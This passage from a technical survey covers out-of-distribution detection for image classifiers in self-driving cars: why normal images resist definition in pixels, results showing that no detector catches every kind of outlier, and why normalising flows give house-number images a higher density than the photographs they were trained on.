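Girard-Satabin and colleagues support the third premise. They write that few possible pixel arrays make sense as images, "and one cannot describe which ones". They want to prove statements like "for every image that contains pedestrians, the car avoids all of them". Neither half of this statement can be written down, because the first requires a description of all images with pedestrians and the second requires the pedestrians' locations in each image. A method that could extract this information from pixels without mistakes would already solve most of the problem the network is meant to solve.

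People don't know how to write a usable definition in terms of pixels, though nobody has proved that it's impossible. In one sense definitions already exist, because a trained stop sign classifier is a very long formula that takes an array of pixels and returns "stop sign" or "not a stop sign". But no one can read that formula and tell where it goes wrong, so it doesn't meet Salay and Czarnecki's requirement that a person who examines a specification be able to understand the limits of the set it describes.

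The training images can't serve as the definition either, because they are a finite sample, while a specification covers every possible input. Salay and Czarnecki found that without a specification, engineers can't use about half of the methods for checking and testing software that are recommended by ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety.

For the fourth premise, Salay and Czarnecki try to define "pedestrian" by parts. An object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all suitably connected, and is standing. This is incomplete even in words, because a person in a wheelchair whose head is hidden behind a post is also a pedestrian. They can still write it as a precise formula in logic:

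Object(I) and there exist l, l′, t, a, a′, h in I such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Head(h), Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′), l ≠ l′ and a ≠ a′

A computer can't apply the formula to a photograph until someone defines "Leg" in terms of pixels, and a leg under a long coat is no easier to define than a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest a partial solution, the deformable part model, which represents a body as a jointed wire frame that a program can fit to an image. People can understand the frame, but the model still learns partly from examples.

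### Three pixel rules for a stop sign

An example shows how attempts at a definition fail. Suppose an engineer wants a rule that accepts only photographs of German stop signs.

| Rule | Normal images it rejects | Abnormal images it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30% of the pixels have red above 150 and green and blue below 80 | A sign in shadow, whose paint gives 90, 20 and 25 | A tomato, a fire engine |
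| At least 30% of the pixels have a red value at least twice the green and twice the blue | A sign in glare, whose paint gives 255, 190 and 180 | The same two, and a brick wall whose bricks give 150, 70 and 60 |
| Eight straight edges of equal length, meeting at 135 degrees, enclose an area that passes the second rule | A sign seen at an angle, or with one corner behind a branch | A blank red octagon, or one that says "SHOP" |

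All three rules reject the blue stop sign, as they should on a German road, but each repair causes a new problem. The second rule compares the colours with each other so that it can accept signs in shadow, but this makes it accept the brick wall too. The third rule rejects the bricks, the tomato and the fire engine, but it depends on edges, which also have to be defined in pixels. A program might count an edge wherever neighbouring pixels differ by more than some threshold. Fog can reduce the contrast at a sign's outline to below that threshold, and the shadow of a lamp post across the sign can create an edge unrelated to the sign's shape.

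Combining the rules doesn't help much. If an image has to pass all of them, the combination rejects every normal image that fails even one. If an image only has to pass one, the combination accepts every abnormal image that passes any of them. The engineer could add exceptions, such as "a branch may cover one corner", but would then need a pixel rule for branches.

### Regions around examples, and simulators

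Cordeiro and colleagues use "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will encounter in use, and they state that in most cases "there is no precise mathematical definition of the data manifold". Researchers have tried several ways to write specifications without a definition. The most common is to approximate the manifold by small regions around the training images. An image lies in such a region, and so counts as normal, if none of its pixels differs from the same pixel in the training image by more than a small amount ε.

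One problem is length. In the field's standard format, a statement about the region around a single small image takes a couple of thousand lines, and a training set can contain hundreds of millions of items. Newer specification languages avoid this length by referring to the dataset instead of copying it out.

The more serious problem is that the regions contain almost no new images. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distances between MNIST digits on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The largest ε in a 2021 competition for verification programs was 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 grey levels. Any two images of the same digit were further apart than that, and the regions covered 0% of the test images. Even tiny movements count as large changes under this measure of distance, because shifting a digit one pixel to the right can turn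 some pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to nearly white.

Larger regions soon contain meaningless images. At ε = 0.5, the region around every training image includes the same plain grey image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a simulator, a program that draws road scenes from a list of settings such as the weather and the position of each pedestrian. Each setting has a fixed meaning, like a column in a table. Let s be a list of settings, g(s) the image that the simulator draws from it, and f the network. The statement to prove is then "for every s, the output f(g(s)) is safe given s". It doesn't have to describe pedestrians in pixels, because s already includes their positions. It also covers every image the simulator could draw, including those it hasn't drawn yet.

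The guarantee covers only what the simulator can draw. A pedestrian is defined as whatever pattern the simulator draws for one, so a person in a costume that its programmers never thought of isn't covered. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried the idea on a toy road scene and expect a realistic simulator to need thousands or even millions of settings. An outlier detector would also have to find settings that reproduce a given photograph, and no simulator reproduces a real photograph exactly.

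### Letting a network stand in for the concept

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use a second network in place of the missing definition. They train this "specification network" to recognise stop signs. The safety rule becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the car's network must brake", which a slightly modified version of an existing verification program can check.

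They treat "in-distribution" in the same way, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. An autoencoder restores images like its training data well and others badly, so they count an image as normal if the restored version is close to the original. They used this condition in a search for MNIST inputs that a network classifies with too little confidence. The search returned recognisable digits with the condition, but without it the results were often random noise and never looked close to a real digit.

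However, any proof is only as reliable as the second network. If both networks overlook stop signs covered in stickers, the proof succeeds but the car still doesn't stop. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the two on different data, which makes shared mistakes less likely but can't rule them out. Nothing defines what the second network should detect, so the grounding problem applies to it as well. A later section covers detectors that apply logical rules to such networks, and what happens when the networks themselves receive outliers. To keep the proofs manageable, Xie and colleagues also kept their experiments small, shrinking the traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels and using networks with a few dozen neurons or fewer per hidden layer.

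A learned stand-in can also fail completely. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network from Audi that takes camera images and suggests where the car should drive next. They call it "practically impossible" to express "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels, so they trained a small extra network to recognise such bends from values in the Audi network's last layers. Using this extra network, they proved, under certain assumptions, that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. But an extra network trained to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes did little better than a coin toss. They suspect that the last layers keep only the information needed for steering, so information about other cars has already been lost.

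Geng and colleagues look for the definition inside the classifier itself. Each neuron in their networks is either on (its output is positive) or off. For each digit, they record which neurons are on for at least a share δ of the training images and which are off for at least that share. These neurons form the digit's activation pattern, and an image fits if it matches the pattern at every one of them. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern and so makes it harder to fit, as the results for the digit 1 show:

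| δ | Test images of a 1 that fit (of 1,135) | Other digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ at 0.99, a verification program proved that the network classifies every possible input that fits the pattern as a 1. Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of that digit, compared with 0% for small regions.

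This is a weak definition of normal images. For all ten digits together, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images fit their own digit's pattern at this setting, so a detector based on the patterns would flag about a fifth of ordinary images. The proof also covers only the network's output, so an input that looks like nothing at all may fit the pattern for 1, and the network is then guaranteed to call it a 1. Retraining the network changes the patterns, just as it changes the network's scope in the proposal by Guérin and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues report that no pattern exists when δ is 1.00.

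### Partial rules and human eyesight

Salay and Czarnecki accept that engineers can't write a complete definition and ask them to write the strongest partial one they can. It can include sufficient conditions, like the list of body parts, and necessary conditions, like "a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall". It can also refer to the surroundings, since a human figure in a shop window is probably a mannequin. When its network has low confidence, a car could fall back on the height rule and treat anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian.

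The partial definition doesn't classify the many objects that meet its necessary conditions but not its sufficient ones. Most of the conditions also have to be expressed in terms of pixels. Even height in feet can't be determined from pixels alone, because a nearby child and an adult farther away can take up the same number of pixel rows.

An invariant is a partial rule that avoids the grounding problem. It specifies a change to the image that must not change the answer. For example, a picture with a pedestrian still has one after every pixel moves one place to the right. A programmer can write this shift exactly without knowing what a pedestrian is. But the rule only links one image to another, so it doesn't determine which images contain pedestrians.

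In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) extend this idea to changes such as frost, blur and brightness. They argue that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the system's either, so they use human eyesight to decide how much change a system must tolerate. They measure visual change on a scale from 0 to 1, based on an existing formula that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the picture, count as 0.

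About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in experiments with eight kinds of visual change. Hu and colleagues used the results for frost to derive two requirements. A system's accuracy must not fall at visual changes up to 0.84, and its answers must stay as consistent as before at changes up to 0.91.

These limits give a reasoned answer to one hard case from the previous section, the photograph that someone gradually damages. However, a detector in a car can't compute the visual change, because the formula compares the damaged image with the original and the car has only the damaged one. Each new task and each new kind of damage also needs its own experiment with people. The method also assumes that the original shows a car, so, like the other invariants, it doesn't define "car".

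### What car engineers do

Engineers who build these systems describe the same difficulty. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies that work on automated driving. One rejected the classical method of writing requirements first and then breaking them down into smaller ones, because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". Another asked, "What is the scenario space for pedestrian children?" and wondered whether to divide that space by the size of the child in the image or by the surroundings, and how to tell whether the data was varied enough.

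Even labelling the examples requires definitions that nobody has written. Labellers for one company have to mark whether each vehicle is in the car's own lane. An interviewee said the labellers get confused when the car is changing lanes, because it's unclear which lane is then its own.

The engineers start with rough requirements and refine them through test drives, simulations and recorded scenarios. The requirements therefore depend on collected examples, and the interviewees said that rare and dangerous situations are the hardest to collect.

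Hodge and colleagues say a complete operating domain is very hard to write. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, consider it impossible. They argue that anything physically possible can happen on a road, so every division of the world into relevant and irrelevant conditions is wrong somewhere. Engineers still have to choose a division because the document has to be finite. For example, designers of a car for motorways might leave out cyclists because the law bans them there, but the car could still meet one.

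## Why no detector can catch every kind of outlier

Even if an engineer knew the true density of normal images at every array of pixels, the detector would still depend on an assumption about the outliers, because outliers don't all come from a single distribution. Cats, house numbers, blue stop signs and television static are all outliers for a classifier of German traffic signs, and a score that separates one of them from normal images may fail on another.

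### A test on a single image

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat detection as a hypothesis test. P is again the distribution of normal images. Given one image x, the detector has to choose between two hypotheses:

- H₀: x comes from P.
- H₁: x comes from some other distribution Q, which the detector doesn't know.

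Statisticians usually run tests like this on a collection of samples. If a camera that films many kinds of sign sends 500 pictures of stop signs in a row, something has changed, even though each picture is normal by itself. A car has to evaluate each image as it arrives, so it can't rely on how often each sign appears.

Proposition 1 of their paper states that no score works against every Q. For any score, even one computed from the exact density of P, there are distributions Q that differ from P but that the detector can't tell apart from P better than by guessing. At every threshold it flags the same share of outliers as of normal images, so its AUROC is 50%. The only condition is that different images share the same score often enough to matter, which is easy to meet when a score reduces 3,072 pixel values to one number.

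The proof constructs such a Q in two steps:

1. Draw a score s exactly as often as P would produce it.
2. Choose an image with that score, but in different proportions from P. To do this, take some of the images that score s, multiply their probability by a number λ between 0 and 1, and rescale so that the total is 1 again.

If the selected images are half of all images with score s, and λ is 0.5, their share falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. Q therefore differs from P, but the scores have the same distribution under both, and the detector uses only the score.

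Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath illustrate this with points on a plane whose two coordinates each follow a standard bell curve. The density of a point depends only on its distance from the centre. They then move each point around the centre until it lies on a diagonal line, keeping its distance, and therefore its density, the same. The points now form a line instead of a round cloud, but no score based only on density can detect the difference.

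### Four traffic signs

The same thing happens in a made-up example with only four possible images. P is the source of normal images, and Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are possible sources of outliers.

| Image | P | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 40% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Give way | 40% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| No entry | 10% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Parking | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0% |

A detector that uses the density of P gives "no entry" and "parking" the same high outlier score, and "stop" and "give way" the same low one. Q₁ only moves probability between signs with equal scores, so a detector that flags the two rare signs flags 20% of the normal images and 20% of the images from Q₁.

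A detector designed for Q₁ would flag "stop" and "parking", which Q₁ produces twice as often as P. It catches every image from Q₁, though it also flags half of the normal ones. But this detector can't detect Q₂, which has the same total probability as P for "stop" and "parking" together. A compromise is to rank the signs from most to least suspicious as parking, no entry, stop, give way. The AUROC of each detector is:

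| Detector | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low density under P | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Designed for Q₁ | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Compromise | 67% | 80% | 20% |

The compromise has no tied scores, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply to it. It still does much worse than guessing on Q₃, which produces only the sign with the lowest, or most normal, score. Any fixed score has this weakness, because some source could produce only the images that score lowest.

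### The best test when the outliers are known

The detector designed for Q₁ uses the likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more often the outlier source produces an image than the normal source does. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, this is the best possible score when both distributions are known. Among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one that flags the images with the highest ratios catches the most outliers. This works because flagging an image adds p(x) to the false-alarm rate and q(x) to the share of outliers caught, so the images with the highest ratios add the most detections for a given increase in false alarms.

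Because this holds at every rate of false alarms, the likelihood ratio also gives the highest AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out. They also show how to turn the ratio into the probability that an image is an outlier. If α is the share of outliers among all incoming images and LR is the ratio, then

P(outlier | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · LR))

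If one image in 1,000 is an outlier, the ratio has to be above 999 before an image is more likely to be an outlier than not.

In practice nobody knows q, so researchers replace it with a guess. Even a detector that seems to make no guess may contain one. For example, flagging low-density images is the best choice if q is constant, because ranking images by the likelihood ratio is then the same as ranking them by low density. A constant q means that outliers are spread evenly over all pixel arrays, so most look like television static. Zhang and Wischik find a different guess in detectors that flag an image when the classifier's probabilities are spread over many classes. Such a detector is ideal if outliers resemble normal images, except that images the classifier is unsure about are more common among them.

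### How a wrong model can beat the right one

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-dimensional example of what happens when a detector doesn't use q. Normal data come from a bell curve with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The detector models the normal data as a bell curve with mean μ and flags values far from μ, where the density is low. The correct model has μ = 0.

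The correct model gives −2 and 2 the same score. But 2 is about 7.4 times as common among outliers as in normal data, and −2 almost never occurs among outliers. The likelihood ratio, e^(2x − 2), increases with x, so the best detector flags high values and accepts low ones. A density model whose mean is far to the left comes close to the best detector, because larger values are then further from its mean.

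The AUROC has an exact formula here. Let X be a random normal value and Y a random outlier. The detector ranks them correctly if Y is further from μ than X is, which happens when Y − X and Y + X − 2μ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent bell curves with variance 2, so

AUROC = Φ(√2) · Φ(√2(1 − μ)) + (1 − Φ(√2)) · (1 − Φ(√2(1 − μ)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. This yields:

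| Mean of the model, μ | AUROC |
|---|---|
| −3 | 92.1% |
| −1 | 91.9% |
| 0 (correct) | 85.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 14.5% |

The likelihood ratio reaches an AUROC of 92.1%, so the model with μ = −3 is nearly optimal for detection, although it describes the normal data very badly. It does well only because its mean happens to be shifted away from the outliers. If the outliers had mean −2, its AUROC would be about 8%, while the correct model would still get 85.5%. The correct model is therefore safer when nobody knows which side the outliers are on.

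Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found a similar effect with images. They needed normal images whose density they knew exactly, so they generated them with a published normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10. A normalising flow is a network that can both generate images and compute their densities. They then briefly trained a smaller flow on 40,000 of these images. With faces from CelebA as outliers, the true density gave an AUROC of 96%, and the smaller flow's poor estimate of it gave 98%.

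### What it means for detection to be learnable

A real detector doesn't know P either and has to learn from examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when this can succeed. Their learning algorithm receives n labelled normal images and no outliers. It returns a classifier that assigns each image to a known class or to "outlier". The risk of a classifier is its average error on a mixture of normal images and outliers:

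risk = (1 − α) · (error on normal images) + α · (error on outliers)

Detection is learnable for a given collection of pairs (P, Q) if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk achievable with the chosen type of classifier as n grows. The gap between the two risks must stay within a bound that is the same for every pair in the collection and shrinks to zero as n grows.

If the collection includes all possible pairs of normal and outlier sources, detection isn't learnable, except in trivial cases such as a classifier that can only accept images. Suppose, for example, that the outlier source produces the same images as the normal source. The best strategy is then to accept everything if 10% of incoming images are outliers, and to flag everything if 90% are, with an error of 10% either way. The training images are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to determine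 which strategy is better, no matter how many it has.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of outliers, so not knowing that share isn't the only obstacle. The four signs illustrate the reason. Separate detectors can reach 75% on Q₁ and 80% on Q₂, an average of 77.5%, but no single detector averages more than the compromise's 73.5%.

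Detection can be unlearnable even if no image can come from both the normal source and the outlier source. Fang and colleagues show this for classifiers of limited flexibility, though the same limit normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove it for classifiers of unlimited flexibility. For example, a normal source might pick numbers from a secret list of a million, while an outlier source always returns one number missing from the list. After 1,000 examples, almost every normal number is still new to the detector, so being new doesn't distinguish the outlier.

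Garov and Chaudhuri then add further restrictions. They also relax the definition of "learnable" by letting the algorithm determine when it has seen enough examples, so nobody has to know the required number in advance. Every row in the table assumes that normal images and outliers never coincide.

| Further restriction | Learnable in the relaxed sense? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
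| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates normal images from outliers | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| The density of normal images, or of outliers, changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| The normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex, and normal images have a density | Yes | No |

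When a gap of known size τ separates normal images from outliers, a simple algorithm is to accept every image within distance τ of a training image. It never accepts an outlier, and it accepts more of the normal images as the training set grows. Gradual densities help in a similar way, because if the density of normal images has to fade to zero before the outliers begin, most normal images lie some distance from any outlier.

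These guarantees are of little use for estimating how many photographs a real detector needs. Pixel values have a known range, so the condition on width always holds, but the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. A small region around each example may cover very little, as in the last section, where the regions around MNIST digits contained none of the test images. Convexity is implausible for photographs, because every blend of two normal images would also have to be normal, including a stop sign faded halfway into a parking sign.

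Fang and colleagues have another positive result, but its practical use is limited. For common types of neural network, if normal images and outliers never overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital images. But an algorithm could meet the definition of learnability by memorising its training images and flagging all others. In the worst case, this requires a number of examples comparable to the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size.

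A detector could also keep adjusting its threshold to the unlabelled images it receives after release. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that such a detector still needs an assumption. If more images than before get high outlier scores, normal images may have changed, or outliers that resemble unusual normal images may have arrived. The unlabelled data can look identical in both cases, but the threshold should rise only in the first.

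### Are real outliers this awkward?

An engineer could object that the outliers in these proofs are contrived. The Q in Proposition 1 is built around the weaknesses of one detector, and Q₁ produces only ordinary traffic signs, which nobody would call outliers. Real outliers, such as animals that run onto a road, aren't chosen to match the scores of normal images.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath partly agree. They consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10's source would never produce a house number, however many pictures it supplied, though they note that nobody can test this assumption, and a later section covers the dispute over it. If it's true, the exact density of normal images is zero at every house number, and a low-density detector using this density would make no mistakes. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't rule out a perfect detector for a restricted family of outliers, but it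 means that a claim about a detector's quality is incomplete unless it describes that family.

The learnability results also describe worst cases, since one difficult pair of distributions is enough to make a whole collection unlearnable. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may work reasonably well because real data have helpful properties and test sets contain average cases. Neither paper establishes which of these properties real photographs have. A detector's success on several sets of outliers supports its assumptions for similar outliers, but normal images alone can't confirm those assumptions.

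How reasonable an assumption is depends on the application. An engineer who expects a few known kinds of outlier can collect examples and train on them, as a later section describes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* questions whether this suits autonomous driving, where the outliers are different each time. Assuming a gap is easier to defend when outliers differ from normal images in both subject and style, as photographs of animals differ from MNIST digits. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can be learned in such cases with a suitable type of classifier, but they leave open when it can be learned for outliers that closely resemble normal images. The blue stop sign is one of these harder cases. It has the usual shape and word, so a detector can catch it only if the detector's score depends on colour.

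## Density estimation and its failure on images

A detector can learn how common different images are, so nobody has to write constraints that define, for example, a stop sign in pixels. Engineers train a model to estimate the density of the training images, and the detector flags any new image whose density is too low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. The reasoning is that a classifier has probably seen few examples in regions of low density, so its answers there are unreliable.

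For a long time, no model could estimate the density of photographs well enough for researchers to try this. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) describes how newer models, such as normalising flows, made good estimates possible. When researchers then tested the idea on images, outliers often ranked as more normal than the training data.

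### How a normalising flow computes a density

A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into another list of numbers, z, of the same length. Training shapes the network so that the lists it produces from training images look like random noise in which every number follows a standard bell curve. The density of that noise has a simple formula, and the change-of-variables formula converts it into a density for the image:

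log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the noise at z, the point where the image lands, and it is highest at the centre of the bell curve. The second is the volume term. ∂f/∂x is a table of how fast each output number changes with each input number, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales the volume of a tiny region around x. The region keeps its probability when f moves it. If its volume grows tenfold, the same probability is spread over ten times the space, so the density at x is ten times the density at z.

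We can check the formula on a single number. Suppose we describe a photograph only by its average brightness x, and the flow is z = 10x − 5, which stretches everything by a factor of 10. A brightness of 0.5 maps to z = 0, where the bell curve's density is 0.399, so the density of that brightness is 10 × 0.399 = 3.99. A brightness of 0.7 maps to z = 2, where the bell curve's density is 0.054, so its density is 0.54. A detector that flags low densities would therefore flag 0.7 before 0.5.

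For an image with 3,072 values, the determinant is expensive to compute unless the network has a special structure. Many flows use coupling layers, which split the values into two groups. A layer copies the first group unchanged and feeds it to a small network, which outputs a shift t and a scale s for each value in the second group:

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s)

The layer is easy to reverse because the first group is still available for recomputing t and s. The layer's volume term is the sum of the s values. A flow stacks many such layers and changes the grouping from one to the next.

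Training raises the average log-density of the training images. Total probability is always 1, so raising the density in some places lowers it in others, and the detector relies on outliers lying where the density falls.

Researchers usually report densities in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher density. A model that assigned the same density to every possible array of pixel values would score 8 bits per dimension, because each value has 256 levels.

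### House numbers that look more normal than the training images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one flow on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST. Both used Glow, a published design with coupling layers. They then measured the average bits per dimension of several kinds of image:

| Images | Flow trained on CIFAR-10 | Flow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
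| Unused images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Outliers (SVHN house numbers; MNIST digits) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A single flat colour (mid-grey; black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixel values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The house numbers need 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than the CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 dimensions the difference is 3,302 bits, so the flow gives a typical house number about 2³³⁰², or 10⁹⁹⁴, times the density of a typical photograph like those it was trained on. The gap between MNIST digits and clothes is 1.125 bits per dimension over 784 dimensions, or 882 bits. The densities of house numbers are higher throughout their distribution, not just for a few extreme images, although their range overlaps with that of the photographs. When Serrà and colleagues used a Glow density to detect SVHN, the AUROC was 8.3%, far worse than guessing, but the same density detected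 random noise perfectly.

The reversal also appeared with other data and other models. A flow trained on the faces of CelebA gave house numbers a higher density than faces, and a flow trained on ImageNet gave house numbers and, by a smaller margin, CIFAR-10 a higher density than ImageNet images. Nalisnick and colleagues got the same result with a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes and gives an approximate density. Averaging five flows changed almost nothing. Stopping the training early wouldn't have helped either, because house numbers had the higher density throughout training.

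But the failure disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A flow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST correctly gives Fashion-MNIST images a lower density than handwritten digits. Someone who tested only in this direction would have concluded that the method works.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the noise term, as they should, but much higher on the volume term. So they built a version of Glow whose layers shift values without scaling them, which makes the volume term the same for every image. This model still assigned higher density to house numbers than to photographs, so a varying volume term can't be the whole cause.

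The constant-volume flow is simple enough to analyse. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated its log-density around the average image, which is nearly the same for both collections. What remains is the difference in how widely pixel values vary around that average:

average log p for SVHN − average log p for CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ depend on the network's weights for red, green and blue. The other three numbers are how much greater the variance of each colour is in CIFAR-10 than in SVHN, added up over all pixels. For red, the variance is 61.9 in CIFAR-10 and 49.6 in SVHN. Squares can't be negative, so the approximation predicts a higher density for house numbers whatever the weights are. They say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The analysis also predicts that an image's density should rise when its pixel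 values move towards mid-grey, and it did for both collections.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that the means and variances of single pixels are a poor guide to whether two collections of images overlap. For example, points in a ball in the hole of a ring have the same mean as points in the ring and a smaller variance in every direction, but the ball and the ring don't touch. They found that a flat boundary separates MNIST from FashionMNIST completely. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a network with three hidden units classified more than 95% of each collection correctly.

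This is a good objection to the word "inside", but the detector still fails. The tiny network learned the boundary from examples of both collections, while a density model is trained on only one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) showed in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a flow can also separate two collections if it is explicitly trained to give one a high density and the other a low one. Ordinary training does not include this objective. A flow would get the highest possible training score by putting all its density on the training images and none on new images of the same kind. Flows stop far short of this, so the design of the network determines where the remaining density goes.

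### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues explain the reversal by what a coupling layer must do to produce a high density. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.60 and 0.62. The small network might use the first to output a shift of −0.60 and a stretching factor exp(s) of 20. The second pixel then becomes (0.62 − 0.60) · 20 = 0.4, close to the centre of the bell curve, and the stretching adds log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to the log-density. A second pixel of 0.90 would instead become 6, where the bell curve is about 60 million times lower than at 0.4. An image therefore gets a high density when its pixels are easy to predict from neighbouring pixels.

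This ability carries over to images unlike the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small flow on images of clothes and tested it on handwritten digits, and its layers predicted the missing pixels of the digits just as well. The scales were largest in flat areas, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black.

Layers can also pass information to one another. In another flow, each layer had to predict one half of the picture from the other half. The first layer did this badly, but the later ones reproduced their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, which should be impossible for a network trained only on clothes. This happened because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

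In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the density comes from such local detail. They trained separate Glow flows on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images. All four ranked images in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96, so the training data hardly affected the ranking. Flows trained only on patches of 8 by 8 pixels correlated with the full flows at above 0.95. Even a simple histogram of each pixel's difference from the average of its neighbours reached 0.83.

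They also combined pairs of photographs using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each mixture took the strengths of the waves from one photograph and their positions from the other. A person looking at the mixture sees the content of the photograph that supplied the positions. But the mixture's density correlated strongly with that of the photograph that supplied the strengths (above 0.8) and hardly at all with that of the other (below 0.05).

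The flows have thus learned the same smoothness constraints that Fariha and colleagues' program would find in raw pixels. A blue stop sign is as smooth as a red one, so a density made up mostly of local predictions gives little reason to flag it.

If the design of the network causes the problem, a different design might fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues forced the small networks inside the coupling layers to pass information through a narrow bottleneck, which makes it hard to copy local detail. With a bottleneck of 50 or 10 numbers, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave clothes a much higher density than digits. For a flow trained on faces, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but house numbers still got a slightly higher density than faces. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, with layers that connect all values to each other. The AUROC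 for detecting digits rose from 15% to 81%, although the new flow was a worse model of clothes, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

Just and Ghosal reported even better results with models that use neither convolutions nor coupling layers. A single multi-dimensional bell curve fitted to CIFAR-10 detected SVHN with an AUROC of 100%, and so did a type of flow called MAF. The results were worse on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where the bell curve reached 86.5%, a small MAF about 92%, a large MAF 73.5%, and the most flexible flow they tried only 50%.

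All these changes assume that outliers differ from normal images in their large-scale structure and that the new design captures that structure. Without outliers to test on, an engineer can't tell whether l should be 10 or 100, or whether a small MAF is safer than a large one. Kirichenko and colleagues had more success when they trained flows on the features of a pretrained classifier instead of on pixels, an approach covered in a later section.

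### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà and colleagues attributed the failure to how simple an image is. They used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to compare the densities of twelve image collections. Flat colours had the highest density, followed by handwriting and clothes on black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. To change simplicity alone, they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single flat colour. The density rose steadily as the blocks grew.

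They measured complexity by the size of the file that a lossless compressor such as PNG produces. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-density was below −0.9. They point out that replacing the density with the negative of the file size would give almost the same detector.

Their repair subtracts the complexity from the score:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

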